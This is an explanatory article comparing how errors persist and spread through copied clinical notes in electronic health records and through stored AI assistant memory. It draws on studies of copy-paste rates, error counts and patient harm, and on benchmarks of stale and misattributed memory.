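# Error propagation through persistent notes, from electronic health records to agent memory

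## What is a persistent note, and how does an error spread through it?

A persistent note is text kept for later readers, who rely on it because they were not present when it was written. Hospitals keep such notes about patients in electronic files that many people read and add to. AI assistants now keep them about their users, so that people do not have to explain their circumstances again in every conversation. In both settings, a reader who relies on a note that contains a mistake accepts the mistake and may repeat it in the next note.

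### The clinical record

An electronic health record (EHR) is the digital file of a patient's notes, orders, results and lists, shared by everyone who treats the patient. It builds up over many visits and care settings, according to the eCQI Resource Center's *Electronic health record (EHR)*, a US government glossary entry. Another government page, *Electronic Health Records*, lists its contents as progress notes, diagnoses, medications, allergies, vital signs, images, laboratory results and billing data.

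Progress notes and lists matter most here. A progress note is the dated entry in which a clinician records a patient's state, the assessment and the plan. A hospital patient usually gets a new one every day. The problem list (the patient's diagnoses), the medication list and the allergy list are separate from the notes, and staff edit them in place. Notes also include content from these lists. At the hospital described in *Writing Practices Associated With Electronic Progress Notes*, the note template has sections for problems, allergies and medications before the physical examination and the plan. Where the software fills such a section from a list, one wrong list item appears in every new note.

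Entries in a chart can also contradict each other. Doctors, nurses and medical assistants all add to the allergy list, as *Using the Electronic Health Record to Facilitate Drug Allergy Delabeling* explains, and most systems don't require details of the reaction. Facts about the same allergy may be in laboratory results or free-text notes that aren't linked to the list.

The author of a note can type or dictate text or copy it from elsewhere in the chart, and the system can automatically insert templated text, such as current laboratory results. Some record systems log the origin of every character, so the share of text from each source can be measured. Grattan, Florig and colleagues (2026) used such a log for an intensive care unit in Oregon in *The Growing Use of Copy-Paste*. In notes by residents, the doctors in training who write most of the notes, 50% of the text was copied, 34% was templated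 and 16% was typed or dictated.

In *Copy Tools in the Electronic Health Record*, Corby, Ash and colleagues (2025) distinguish copy-paste, which copies chosen passages, from copy-forward, which starts a new note from the whole of an earlier one. The difference matters for error because someone who pastes a passage has at least selected it, while someone who copies a note forward has to find whatever is no longer right in it. Clinicians interviewed by Corby and colleagues admitted that they sometimes forget to update copied text, especially when the ward is hectic.

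### Agent memory

A language model carries nothing from one conversation to the next unless the software around it stores text and supplies it again. Here, agent memory means the text that an AI assistant or agent (a model that acts through tools) keeps outside the model and reads again in later sessions. *Memory in the Age of AI Agents* (Hu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) also uses the term for changes to the model's own parameters, but only stored text resembles a patient's chart closely enough for the comparison to be useful.

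A persistent note can take several forms. The simplest is a collection of saved facts, each stored as a separate entry. *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait* (2026) found that ChatGPT stores its memory this way. Another is a single profile of the user, which the model rewrites whenever it learns something. LangChain, a company that makes software for building agents, says in its documentation that rewriting becomes error-prone as the profile grows. It says a collection is less likely to lose information, but the model has to find and change old entries, and some models add new ones too readily instead.

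Other systems store episodes, which are records of particular events such as one exchange or one tool call. Consolidation turns several entries or logs into a shorter summary, rule or profile. *Memory for Autonomous LLM Agents* (Du, 2026) gives the example of a user who corrects a date format on January 5, January 12 and February 1. Those three episodes may become one general entry: the user prefers day before month. Some agents also keep memory files. With Anthropic's *Memory tool*, the model creates, reads, edits and deletes files in a directory that persists between sessions, and it has a standing instruction to check that directory before doing anything else.

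Information passes through the same steps in every form of persistent note. *MemDoctor* (Jiang, Liao and colleagues, 2026) divides them into four stages: write, update, retrieve and answer. Each stage has a rough counterpart in a hospital.

| Stage | In an assistant | In a hospital |
|---|---|---|
| Write | The model turns part of a conversation into a memory entry | A clinician types a finding into a note or adds an item to a list |
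| Update | The model merges, rewrites or deletes entries | A clinician copies yesterday's note forward and edits it, or revises a list |
| Retrieve | Software or the model selects the entries the model will see | A template pulls in list items; a clinician opens some notes and skips others |
| Answer | The model replies or acts | A clinician decides, prescribes or operates |

Jiang and colleagues call a stage faulty when a needed fact is correct in its input but not in its output. Applied to medical charts, this rule distinguishes a doctor who misheard the patient (a fault at the write stage) from one who never opened the right note (a fault at the retrieve stage), though both may lead to the same wrong prescription.

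The analogy between health records and agent memory is weakest when a note is updated. When a doctor copies a note forward, the old note stays in the chart, so a reader who suspects an error can compare the two. A model that rewrites a profile replaces the old text, which leaves nothing to check the new version against unless the software keeps earlier versions or the raw log (the unedited record of messages and actions by people and the model).

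The stages also form a loop, because an agent's decisions affect what it writes next, and its notes affect its later decisions. Du points out that a single bad write can therefore contaminate many later steps. The same loop exists in hospitals, where a treatment decision goes into the next day's note.

### Four kinds of error

The entry "takes a blood thinner" (a drug that slows clotting) can be wrong in several ways. It is false when written if the patient has never taken one. It is stale if he took the drug for three months and stopped in March. It is filed under the wrong person if it is true of someone else instead. If he takes a blood thinner and no note mentions it, the error is an omission.

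Deciding between these requires a reference standard, an independent source to check the note against. Grattan and colleagues compared copied text with sources such as the hospital's log of the doses nurses gave. They sorted the mistakes into omission, commission (the note describes something other than what happened) and temporal error (the statement no longer holds). In one example of commission, the log showed that staff had stopped heparin, a blood thinner, while the note contained a plan to continue it. That plan may well have been correct when someone first wrote it. In practice, it is hard to tell a false entry from a stale one, because doing so requires provenance, a record of where the statement came from, who or what wrote it, and when.

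Omissions are hard to notice because the reader has no written statement to question. One note that Grattan and colleagues reviewed left out an antibiotic the patient was due to receive every four hours. Du describes an equivalent in agents, "summarization drift", in which each round of compression drops details that came up rarely. In Du's example, a first-day instruction never to call a live database directly is still there after one summary but gone by the third.

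A note that was correct when written can become wrong if it is reused after the facts change. *"Copy and Paste" Notes and Autopopulated Text in the Electronic Health Records*, published by AHRQ PSNet, a US government patient-safety service, describes a 38-year-old man in hospital after a motorcycle crash. From day 5 to day 10, his doctors' notes repeated an identical examination, including "moves all extremities", which the system had filled in from an earlier note. On day 9, a nurse recorded that he could not move his legs. A scan on day 13 finally showed a large collection of blood pressing on his spinal cord, and he left hospital almost completely paralysed below the neck. The copied phrase was not the only failure, since the team may never have seen the nurse's note, but anyone who relied on the doctors' notes alone would have had no reason to order the scan sooner.

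Assistants have trouble with the same kind of change. In *STALE*, Chao, Bai and colleagues (2026) wrote 400 scenarios in which later information invalidates something the user said before, often without directly contradicting it. The best model they tested in spring 2026 answered 55.2% of the questions correctly.

Facts can end up under the wrong person in more than one way. AHRQ PSNet also reports on a man whose chart listed a caesarean section and a hysterectomy for several years. His wife often came with him to the clinic, and someone had pasted her history into his record. *Frequency and Types of Patient-Reported Errors* (Bell, Delbanco and colleagues, 2020) lists "notes on the wrong patient" among the very serious mistakes that patients reported. A correct record can do the same damage if someone opens it for the wrong patient. *Developing updated and new guidance to promote reliable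 patient identification* describes how a team let a patient in cardiac arrest die because they followed a do-not-resuscitate order in another patient's file.

In a test of assistant memory, *Stale, Misattributed, or Late* (2026) put ten unrelated conversations into one store of 13,435 facts and asked about speakers who shared a name with someone else in the store. In 54% of those cases, the text that reached the model included a fact from another speaker's conversation. Filtering by conversation partner cut this to 30%. This set-up is artificial, and an assistant with a private store for each user should do better, although that store would still hold facts about other people, such as the user's relatives.

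### How one false entry travels

An error in a note can persist, propagate, or be reproduced. Persistence means only that the error stays stored. Propagation means that it reaches further text or decisions. Error reproduction means that it returns in a new entry because it shaped the evidence used to write that entry.

An invented case shows all three. A 68-year-old man comes to an emergency department with a broken hip. He mentions that his doctor once considered a blood thinner for his irregular heartbeat and decided against it. The resident, in a hurry, mistakenly types "takes a blood thinner". If nobody reads the line again, the error only persists. It propagates when a colleague copies the note forward the next morning and a pharmacist adds "blood thinner, dose unknown" to the medication list, from which a template inserts it into every later note. It also affects the patient's care,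 because the surgeon postpones the operation by a day to let the supposed drug wear off.

Months later, a nurse at another clinic asks the man whether he is still on his blood thinner. He takes several pills and remembers that the hospital made a fuss about one of them, so he says yes. The nurse writes "patient reports taking a blood thinner". This is error reproduction, and it is hard to detect because the new entry has a fresh date and gives the patient as its source. The new entry would look the same even if someone had deleted the original.

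Suppose the man tells an assistant the same story while asking about his heartbeat. At the write stage, the model saves "User takes a blood thinner". At the update stage, it merges this into his profile as "User is at risk of bleeding". When he later asks what to take for a headache, the software retrieves the profile and the assistant advises against ibuprofen "because of your blood thinner". He has paracetamol at home anyway, so he doesn't correct the assistant. The assistant's reply is now in the raw log, and when the model next searches the log for things worth remembering, it finds a conversation about his blood thinner and saves a new entry. The new entry is false even though it is grounded, in the sense that the source conversation supports it.

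The distinction between persistence and propagation matters for testing. In *When Errors Become Memories*, Xiao, Wang and colleagues (2026) planted errors in simulated conversations and checked the stored memory and the assistant's replies separately. The errors faded from the replies sooner than from the memory, so a tester who saw only the replies would have concluded too early that some of them were gone. The researchers also distinguished two ways a wrong answer affects later ones. The answer can enter memory directly, or it can change what the user asks next, much as the hospital's mistake changed what the man told the nurse.

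### A simple model of survival and stock

Errors accumulate even where people are fairly careful. Suppose a session is one hospital day or one conversation, and *c* is the probability that somebody catches and removes a given error during a session. If sessions are independent, the error survives *n* of them with probability (1 − *c*)^*n*. At *c* = 0.1, the chance of it lasting ten sessions is 0.9^10, or about 35%.

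New errors arrive in the meantime. If an average of *a* new ones enter per session, the expected number *E* in the record changes according to

*E*(next) = (1 − *c*) × *E*(now) + *a*.

The number of errors in the record, *E*, stops changing when removals equal arrivals (*cE* = *a*), so it settles at *a*/*c*. If a writer adds one error every five sessions (*a* = 0.2) and each error has a 5% chance of being caught per session (*c* = 0.05), the record settles at four errors on average. A record that starts with no errors reaches half that level in about 14 sessions. Halving the rate of new errors lowers the level as much as doubling the catch rate does, but doubling the catch rate also clears existing errors faster.

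The numbers are illustrative, and the model is too optimistic in at least two ways. It treats an error as one object that disappears when someone catches it, but a chart or memory store may hold several copies of the same error, each of which must be corrected separately. If there are five copies, each with an independent 10% chance of being caught in each session, the probability that at least one remains after ten sessions is 88%, compared with 35% for a single copy.

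The model also assumes that old errors do not produce new ones. Suppose instead that each standing error produces *r* new ones per session through copying. The stock then settles at *a*/(*c* − *r*). With the figures above and *r* = 0.03, that level rises from 4 to 10. Once *r* reaches *c*, the stock keeps growing for as long as people use the record.

Errors can return to a record after they have been corrected, as happens with penicillin allergy. Many patients carry an allergy label that proves wrong when a specialist reviews their history or tests them. Monday, Goteti and colleagues (2022), in *Penicillin allergy reinstatement in a cohort of patients previously delabeled*, followed 81 patients whose label a specialist nurse had removed. Staff put it back for 19 of them (23%), after a median of 94 days. Only one of the 19 had had a new reaction, and in 18 cases the record did not mention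 the earlier assessment. Once the label was back, a median of 17 further notes per patient mentioned the allergy. *Diagnostic Communication and the Care That Follows*, a 2026 review, reports that in another group, 15 of 88 patients (17%) wrongly regained the label within twelve months.

Neither study traced each new entry to its source, but the most likely source is the patient. In a separate follow-up that the review cites, 23 of 351 respondents still considered themselves allergic six months after a penicillin test. Correcting the list doesn't change what a patient will tell the next nurse. An assistant that builds its entries from a raw log has a similar weakness, because deleting an entry leaves the old conversation in the log, where the model can extract the same entry again.

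## Why is so much of the clinical record copied, and what does the length cost?

An error is harder to remove once a chart holds several copies of it, so the amount of repeated text affects how long errors last. *Prevalence and Sources of Duplicate Information in the Electronic Medical Record* (Steinkamp, Kantrowitz and Airan-Javia, 2022) analysed every note that staff at Penn Medicine, a health system in Philadelphia, wrote about adult patients from 2015 to 2020. About half of the text in these more than 104 million notes, on almost two million people, repeated something already in the same patient's record.

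### From paper charts to copied notes

Copying was a known problem before most US hospitals had electronic records. The health service of the US Department of Veterans Affairs (VA) introduced its Computerized Patient Record System in the late 1990s, and its clinicians have written electronic notes since 2001–2002. The system works much like a paper chart and holds a lot of its information as free text, according to *A qualitative evaluation of the crucial attributes of contextual Information*. In one review of 33,000 surgical patients, the average chart held 400 free-text documents.

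In *Copying and pasting of examinations within the electronic medical record*, Thielke, Hammond and Helbig searched 167,076 VA records for physical examinations copied from an earlier note. They considered this the riskiest kind of copying, since an examination is supposed to describe the patient on a particular day. Copied examinations made up about 3% of the total but appeared in 25% of patients' charts. The VA warned staff in a policy that indiscriminate copying "lengthens the note, adds information that is unnecessary" and makes it slow to find what happened on a given date.

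Steinkamp and colleagues point out that doctors using paper records had little reason to write out details that were already a few pages back in the same folder. Most electronic records still follow the paper convention of requiring a separate document for each visit and each author, but clinicians can now copy pages of text in seconds.

Electronic health records spread quickly after 2009, when Congress passed a law that paid hospitals and doctors to adopt them. Colicchio, Cimino and Del Fiol (2019), in *Unintended Consequences of Nationwide Electronic Health Record Adoption*, report that adoption among hospitals rose eightfold in six years. In their view, hospitals adopted the systems before anyone had fixed well-known problems such as poor usability. *Novel Note Templates to Enhance Signal and Reduce Noise in Medical Documentation* cites a report that American notes are four times as long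 as notes in other countries.

### How researchers measure repetition

To find repeated text, Steinkamp and colleagues used a program that checked every sequence of ten consecutive words. If the same ten words appeared in the same order in an earlier note about the patient, or earlier in the same note, all ten counted as duplicated. Ten words rarely match by chance, but the method misses paraphrases and some lightly edited text. For example, if a doctor copies a single 19-word sentence and changes the tenth word, the whole sentence counts as new because only nine words in a row match on either side of the change. The true share of repeated information is therefore probably higher than the 50.1% they measured.

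For each piece of duplicated text, the program counted the most recent earlier note containing it as the source. By that rule, 54.1% of duplicated text came from the same author and 45.9% from someone else. The researchers acknowledge that some of the 45.9% may come from templates that several clinicians use. Even so, an error in one person's note can end up in another's, where a reader may mistake it for independent confirmation.

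The share of duplicated text rose from 33.0% in notes from 2015 to 54.2% in notes from 2020, but the true rise was probably smaller. The collection began in January 2015, so a passage copied from a 2014 note would have looked new the first time it appeared. Penn's hospitals also switched to a different record system during the study.

Comparing each note only with the one before it avoids the first problem. Rule, Bedrick and colleagues (2021) did this in *Length and Redundancy of Outpatient Progress Notes Across a Decade*, matching each note at an academic medical centre in Oregon to the same author's previous note on the same patient. The median share of identical text rose from 47.9% in 2009 to 58.8% in 2018, and the median length rose from 401 words to 642.

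Neither method shows how the repeated text got there. That requires a log of each character's origin, like the one Grattan and colleagues used. In *Characterizing the Source of Text in Electronic Health Record Progress Notes* (2017), researchers in San Francisco used such a log to study 23,630 hospital progress notes by 460 medical students, residents and hospitalists (doctors who specialise in hospital patients). They counted text as "copied" if it came from the writer's previous note or another source, such as an imaging report, and as "imported" if it came from a template. In a typical note, 18% of the text was typed, 46% copied and 36% imported, according to ECRI (2017), a US patient-safety organisation. The researchers' conference abstract, *How Original Characterizing the Source of Text in Progress Notes*, puts copied text at 50% and imported text at 33%. Residents copied more and typed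 less than students or hospitalists.

Published percentages differ largely because researchers count different things. Suppose a doctor's daily note has 400 words. She copied 160 from her own note of the day before and 40 from a colleague's. A template supplied another 140, of which 80 are fixed wording and 60 are new laboratory results. She typed the remaining 60. The San Francisco method would give 50% copied. The Penn method would give 70% duplicated, because it also counts the template's fixed wording if the repeated passages are at least ten words long. The Oregon method would give 60%, because it counts the fixed wording but not the colleague's text. Other researchers report the share of notes that contain significant copying, rather than the share of text that was copied. The San Francisco abstract cites earlier work that puts this share of notes at up to 82%.

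How much clinicians copy also depends on the setting. In the Oregon clinics in 2018, an average of 14.7% of the text was copied and 55.9% came from templates, so templates probably produced most of the repetition there. Clinicians copy far more in hospitals, where they write notes daily.

### Why clinicians copy

Copying saves time, which clinicians are short of. The clinicians Corby and colleagues interviewed in 2023 called copy tools "a survival mechanism" and "a necessary evil". They felt pressure to see more patients without more time to write, and one senior doctor admitted to copying more on busy days. All 22 were volunteers, so they may have had stronger views than their colleagues.

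Surgeons face the same pressure. For *Electronic Health Record Workflows in Acute Care Surgery*, Lee, Narayanan and colleagues (2026) interviewed 15 clinicians at a US teaching hospital and observed the surgical teams for about 100 hours. Participants estimated that they used the record for three to four hours of a 12-hour shift. One resident had written in the plan that a patient's feeding tube was out, but the note still contained text copied from the day before that described it as in. The resident said it was tedious to check and edit the copied text every time. A senior surgeon read in a note that a wound had been closed with staples, which he knew was wrong because he never uses staples on skin. He had no time to correct the note and did not tell its author.

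But copying is also useful. A patient's past operations and long-term illnesses don't change from day to day, and the next reader needs to know about them. Several clinicians in the study by Corby et al. said that carrying a note forward keeps its layout consistent, so colleagues can find things quickly. Copying a radiologist's report word for word also avoids mistakes in retyping or dictating it.

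Steinkamp and colleagues tried to measure what would happen without this kind of repetition by calculating how many notes of each type a person would have to open to find 500 words of new text. They called this number "scatter". Notes of telephone calls contain little duplication, but they average only 42 new words each, so a reader would need about 12 of them. Admission notes, which record a patient's history and examination, average 798 new words, so one is more than enough. Daily progress notes have low scatter and high duplication. Steinkamp and colleagues argue that a ban on copying would shorten charts but spread the information over more documents, and that people copy because the software gives them few other ways to keep important facts in view.

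Billing has also made notes longer. For years, payment for a US visit depended partly on how many items the doctor documented, including parts of the history and physical examination. One surgeon in Lee and colleagues' study had built the department's templates to satisfy every such rule. He said he had to list the skin separately in the examination or it would not count. *Following the money* explains that doctors could also justify a higher charge by documenting that counselling took up more than half of the visit, which gave them a financial reason to reuse a sentence saying so.

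How much billing lengthens notes is hard to establish. Rule and colleagues found that notes for visits billed at level 4 were 27.9% longer than those for visits billed at the cheaper level 3, after adjusting for several other factors. However, a more complicated patient can justify both a higher bill and a longer note.

Legal caution also adds text. Corby and colleagues describe clinicians who spend extra time on documentation because they fear lawsuits or refused payments. *Patient Safety Tip of the Week*, from Patient Safety Solutions, summarises an older survey in which physicians said copying improved documentation for legal and billing purposes. A clinician who worries about a lawsuit may find it safer to leave an old line in than to delete it and have to explain the gap.

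Habits and training also matter. In Oregon, residents and other trainees wrote notes 26.3% longer than fully trained doctors did, though with somewhat less repetition from one visit to the next. Clinicians who had joined the centre more recently also wrote longer notes. In the intensive care unit that Grattan and colleagues studied, residents' notes grew by 21% between 2017 and 2022. Corby and colleagues found that clinicians mostly learn to use copy tools from one another. Some residents encouraged medical students to practise with these tools early, while senior doctors told the same students to write their own notes.

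### Did simpler billing rules shorten notes?

The US government has removed some of the reasons to write so much. Since January 2021, the payment level for an outpatient visit no longer depends on the documented history, physical examination or review of systems (a checklist of symptoms for each part of the body), as *Primary Care Physician Perceptions of the Impact of CMS E/M Coding Changes* explains. Similar changes for hospital and emergency care followed in January 2023. Hospital doctors now choose the billing level based on the difficulty of their decisions or the time they spend, according to *How's it going with the new E/M inpatient coding changes* in Today's Hospitalist. *Evaluating Billing Code Distributions in the Emergency Department* reports that the old numerical standards for emergency care encouraged copying and pasting.

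The outpatient reform had little effect on writing time. *Physician Electronic Health Record Use After Changes* (Maisel, Thombley and colleagues, 2023) followed 18,392 doctors in four specialties. A year after the change, these doctors spent 7 to 16 seconds less per visit on documentation, which took roughly two and a half to six minutes. The government had predicted a saving of 19 seconds. The reform may not have caused even this small drop, because documentation time was already falling.

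Writing time is only an indirect guide to length, since pasting a page takes almost no time. But notes do not seem to have become much shorter either. *Two Years After Coding Changes Sought to Decrease Documentation, Notes Remain Bloated*, a study by Epic Research, the research arm of a large record-system company, used data from 384 organisations.

One explanation is that doctors did not trust the new rules. A family physician writing for the American Academy of Family Physicians feared audits and kept writing much the same notes for the first few months, then gradually trimmed them. Old templates are another likely reason, because a template written for the old rules keeps adding the same sections until someone changes it. When Lee and colleagues did their fieldwork in late 2024 and early 2025, some surgical staff still believed that billing rules required them to go through the body system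 by system, in cases where the rules no longer required it or never had.

Emergency notes did become shorter at one large health organisation, which rewrote its standard template when the rules changed in 2023. The average note had between 1,783 and 2,067 words before the change, depending on the year, and 1,195 afterwards, according to EB Medicine's *Did the New CMS 2023 Documentation Guidelines for Emergency Medicine Reduce Note*. The organisation reported a reduction of 872 words from the highest earlier average, but the reduction from the lowest is 588 words, still about a third. The average writing time hardly changed, at 4.44 minutes compared with 4.80. Because the rules and the template changed together, it is unclear how much each contributed, but the outpatient experience suggests that new rules alone do little.

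Patients can also now read their own notes online. In a review, *Impact of Patient Online Record Access on Documentation*, two studies reported longer notes, while a third found a downward trend after a brief rise. Some clinicians also use AI scribes, which listen to a consultation and draft the note. In *Physician Perspectives on Ambient AI Scribes*, 15 of 18 comments about length were negative, and one doctor called the software "too verbose in the history section". Users who had no complaint about length may not have commented on it. As of late 2025, Corby and colleagues knew of no study that had measured whether AI scribes reduce copying.

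### What length costs the reader

Clinical records now contain more text than doctors have time to read. Patterson, Hekman and colleagues (2024), in *Call me Dr Ishmael*, counted the earlier notes available to emergency staff at a Wisconsin hospital when a patient arrived. In 2006, the median was 5 notes with 1,735 words. By 2022, it was 359 notes with 58,662 words, which would take nearly four hours to read at 250 words a minute. Some of that growth comes from additional years of electronic records rather than repetition, but a doctor with a new patient has the same amount to read either way.

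Clinicians read notes very selectively. Chen, Hribar and colleagues (2021), in *Electronic health record note review in an outpatient specialty clinic*, used computer logs from 9,775 follow-up visits to an eye clinic to see which notes staff opened. The ophthalmologists opened a median of one note per visit, and on average 2.6% of those available. Their assistants opened a median of two. These figures do not show that the staff missed anything, since an eye doctor may need only the last eye examination and can usually skip another department's note about a broken wrist.

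Readers also skip much of the text in the notes they do open. In *What do physicians read (and ignore) in electronic progress notes*, Brown, Marquard and colleagues (2014) tracked the eye movements of ten hospital doctors as they read three notes each. The doctors spent most of their time on the "Impression and Plan" section, where the note's writer interprets the findings and decides what to do. They moved quickly through medication lists, vital signs and laboratory results, even where these sections were longer. They then gave a spoken handover, as they would to a colleague taking over the patient, and only 9% of what they said came from outside "Impression and Plan".

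The experiment was small, and the time a doctor spends looking at a section may not reflect how well they understand it. A quick look may also be enough to notice an abnormal result. Still, the doctors skimmed sections that software often fills in automatically. If other readers do the same, a wrong drug in an imported medication list could remain uncorrected after many readings, because few people would look at it closely enough to object. In the simple model of the previous section, longer notes would lower the catch rate *c*. Corby and colleagues' interviewees suspected that authors, too, may check a long note less carefully before signing it.

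Lee and colleagues' observations are the best evidence that information is hard to find, because they watched people search. In one meeting, a senior surgeon asked about a patient's medical history. The resident scrolled through two notes and found nothing, and the surgeon said they would look for it later if it came up. On a ward round, another surgeon opened what he thought was the intensive care note, scrolled past a long list of tests and events, and reached the end without finding an assessment or a plan. The researchers did not measure how often searches failed or how long they took, and they do not report that any patient was harmed in these cases.

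None of these researchers gave clinicians a long and a short version of the same chart and compared what they missed. Without that comparison, it is hard to separate the effect of repeated text from that of a complicated patient, a poor layout or a busy shift. The evidence that clinicians leave most notes unopened and skim parts of the rest is stronger than the evidence that they make worse decisions as a result.

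Clinicians know that readers skim their notes, and this may keep the notes long, because someone who expects few readers has little reason to spend ten minutes removing yesterday's text. A nurse practitioner in Lee and colleagues' study said, "I know that nobody is going to read my note fully", and put more effort into presenting the patient aloud on rounds.

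## How often is copied text wrong, and does it harm patients?

Grattan and colleagues reviewed charts from an intensive care unit in Oregon and found that the copied text in residents' notes contained an average of three errors per note. Copying is riskier in intensive care than on most wards because the patients are very ill and their treatment changes quickly.

The researchers first examined 60,127 daily notes from 2017 to 2022. The copied share of residents' notes rose from 42% to 56%, while the share they typed or dictated fell from 18% to 9%. The researchers looked for errors only in the residents' notes because senior doctors' copying did not increase over the period and their notes were much shorter.

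For this check, the researchers drew 15 notes at random from each month of 2022, 180 in all. They excluded seven because the patient had left the unit on the day of the note. In the other 173, they highlighted the copied text and hid the rest. One reviewer compared the copied statements, wherever possible, with a reference standard such as the log of doses given, signed orders, laboratory results or radiology reports. The reviewer counted an error if the copied text disagreed with these sources about the 24 hours before the note's author last edited the note.

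The reviewer found 521 errors in 149 of the 173 notes (86%).

| Type of error | Number | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Omission | 320 | A wound care team was leaving recommendations, but the plan did not include them |
| Commission | 143 | The plan was to withhold quetiapine, a sedating drug, but the patient was still receiving it |
| Temporal | 58 | The plan was to stop dobutamine, a heart drug, because the patient had improved, but the patient had since worsened and staff had restarted it |

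Some errors were hard to classify. One note contained "No new imaging", copied from a note written two days earlier, although the patient had had two X-rays in the past day. The reviewer classed this as commission, but the statement may well have been true when someone first wrote it. If the reviewer classed other outdated statements the same way, there were more than 58 temporal errors.

Most of the errors (450) were in the assessment and plan, the part on which doctors in the eye-tracking experiment spent most of their reading time. The other 71 were in the review of imaging. However, the reviewer could only count errors in text that could be checked against another record. Three-quarters of the notes contained a copied physical examination, and in 18 notes another author had written the whole examination. An examination leaves no independent record, so the total excludes mistakes in copied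 examinations.

### Did copying cause the errors?

Copying does not necessarily cause the errors found in copied text. A resident who leaves a new antibiotic out of the plan might also have forgotten it when typing the note from scratch. Grattan and colleagues had no uncopied notes for comparison, because all 173 notes contained copied text.

They could still test whether notes with more copied text contained more errors. They found no such relationship for omissions or commissions. Temporal errors did become more common as the copied share rose, but the correlation was weak (0.22, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one). Temporal errors also became slightly more common the longer a patient had been in hospital. Both results make sense if copying causes temporal errors, since copied text takes time to go out of date.

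Copying may still contribute to the other types, even though they showed no correlation with it. In the middle half of the notes, 42% to 67% of each note's text was copied, so there were few lightly copied notes to compare with heavily copied ones.

The number of omissions is also uncertain because the reviewer could not see typed text. If a resident had typed in the new antibiotic, the reviewer might have counted it as missing even though anyone reading the whole note would have seen it.

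Doctors also leave out a lot when they write down what they have just heard. *Lost in transcription*, a study of surgical ward rounds, compared the team's discussions with the patients' notes. Nearly a third of the most important discussion was missing, including diagnoses and discharge plans, while only 4.2% of the notes contained something incorrect. Copying may have contributed to the inaccuracies, but interruptions, parallel conversations and lack of time are equally plausible causes.

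A more cautious estimate, which excludes omissions, is 201 wrong statements in the Oregon notes, or about 1.2 per note. Even this estimate depends on one reviewer in one unit, and nobody measured how often a second reviewer would have agreed. The researchers also say they may have counted some orders that came too late for the note's author to include.

### Counts from other hospitals

Grattan and colleagues describe their error rate as three times that of an earlier study, which found about one error per copied note. That study covered 1,891 notes on 60 patients at a VA hospital. *Safe Practices for Copy and Paste in the EHR* (Tsou, Lehmann and colleagues, 2017), a systematic review of 51 publications, reports that clinicians had copied material into 372 of the notes, but had edited it substantially in nearly 90% of cases and copied only six notes forward unchanged.

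The older study counted copying mistakes and inconsistent text, but apparently not missing facts. Its rate of one error per note is close to the Oregon study's 1.2 when omissions are excluded. Much of the apparent increase may therefore come from a broader definition of error, though the studies also differ in their patients and record systems.

*Copying in medical documentation* (Tsimiklis, Howson and colleagues, 2024) found a much lower rate at an Australian hospital. It checked ward-round notes from medical teams over 48 hours and found erroneous copying in 8.3% of them. There were only eight cases, all in the list of the patient's current issues. The patients had been in hospital for more than two days but were on ordinary medical services, where a list of issues can stay correct for longer than in intensive care. Erroneous copying is also a narrower category than any mismatch between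 the copied text and the chart.

Some figures that look like error rates measure something else. *Perceptions of Current Note Quality* (Stewart, 2015) cites a VA evaluation of 6,322 instances of copying, which found "high-risk copying" in one in ten charts. That figure covers charts where someone copied text in a way that could easily go wrong, whether or not the text was actually wrong.

### What patients find in their notes

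Patients can check statements that hospital logs can't verify, such as whether a doctor examined them or whether they still drink alcohol. In 2017, Bell and colleagues surveyed patients at three US health systems that let them read their notes online. Of 22,889 patients who had read at least one note in the past year, 4,830 (21%) said they had found a mistake, not counting spelling or typing errors. About 9% of all the readers reported a mistake they considered somewhat or very serious, including 2% who considered it very serious.

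Bell and colleagues were able to classify 356 descriptions of very serious mistakes. The largest groups were about diagnoses (98), medical history (85), and medications or allergies (50). Another 24 were about the physical examination, and some of these patients said the doctor had documented an examination that never happened.

One patient had been sober for six years, but the record still listed social drinking, and new doctors believed it. Another had complained of breathing problems for over three months, while the note for each visit described normal breathing. Both errors sound like text carried forward from earlier notes, but these are the patients' own accounts, and the survey did not ask whether copying caused them.

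Only 22% of patients who received the survey answered it, and those who had found a mistake may have been more likely to respond. Other surveys report lower figures. *Assessment of Patients' Ability to Review Electronic Health Record Information* found that 26 of 210 patients (12.4%) had identified errors, and cites earlier work that found 7.7%. It also notes that some reported errors may be disagreements between patient and doctor.

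But patients miss mistakes. In the survey by Bell and colleagues, 31% of respondents who worked in health care had found a mistake, compared with 19% of those who did not. The share was 27% among people who had read four or more notes and 10% among those who had read only one. Patients also will not object to a false statement they believe themselves, such as an allergy they do not have.

An error may stay in a record even after someone finds it. *Adolescent and parental proxy online record access*, a review, cites a study of 614 parents who had found errors in their child's record. Only 56% of them reported the error to the clinician.

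### Five missed diagnoses

Much less is known about how often these errors harm patients. Only two of the 51 publications that Tsou and colleagues reviewed related copying to clinical outcomes. The review's summary reports a finding from one of them, that copying led to 2.6% of certain diagnostic errors.

The figure comes from *Types and Origins of Diagnostic Errors in Primary Care Settings* (Singh, Giardina and colleagues, 2013), which covered a VA facility and a private health system with a combined 212,165 primary care visits in a year. A computer search selected visits that were followed within 14 days by an unplanned hospital stay or another visit. Doctors reviewed 1,343 of these records, plus 614 from other visits as controls. They counted a diagnostic error if the information available at the visit should have led the clinician to the correct diagnosis, or at least to further tests.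 They found 190 errors.

In 14 of the 190 cases (7.4%), the clinician had copied earlier notes into the note for that visit. The reviewers judged that copying mistakes had contributed to the error in 5 of those 14 cases (35.7%), or 2.6% of all 190.

The figure is therefore a share of confirmed diagnostic errors, not a measure of how often copying leads to a missed diagnosis per visit, per patient or per copied note. It is also imprecise because it rests on only five cases (95% confidence interval about 1% to 6%). It cannot establish that copying makes a missed diagnosis more likely, because the reviewers recorded copying only in cases with an error, and clinicians may have copied just as often in visits that went well.

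The true contribution could also be larger. The visits took place in 2006 and 2007, and copying has become more common since then. The reviewers also looked for copying only in the note for the visit itself, so the figure would not include a diagnosis that a clinician missed after reading a false statement copied by a colleague months earlier. However, the reviewers found a failure to review earlier documentation in 29 of the 190 cases (15.3%), so unread notes may have contributed to more missed diagnoses than badly copied ones.

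Some later accounts of the study are inaccurate. Tsou and colleagues describe the 190 errors as cases in which patients needed unplanned care, but 13 came from the control visits, which the researchers had selected because no such care followed. Dean (2018), in *EHR Copy and Paste and Patient Safety*, a commentary published on a US government website, wrongly attributes more than 35% of the 190 errors to copying, which would be at least 67 cases instead of five.

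The second study in the review, by Turchin and colleagues, examined lifestyle advice for people with diabetes. When doctors documented the advice in new words each time, one more session per month was associated with reaching the blood sugar target at more than four times the rate. Advice recorded in the same words as the previous note had no measurable benefit. One explanation is that some doctors copied the sentence without giving the advice again. In that case, the copied text was false, but the missing advice, not the text, affected the patient. Doctors who write new notes may also provide better care in other ways.

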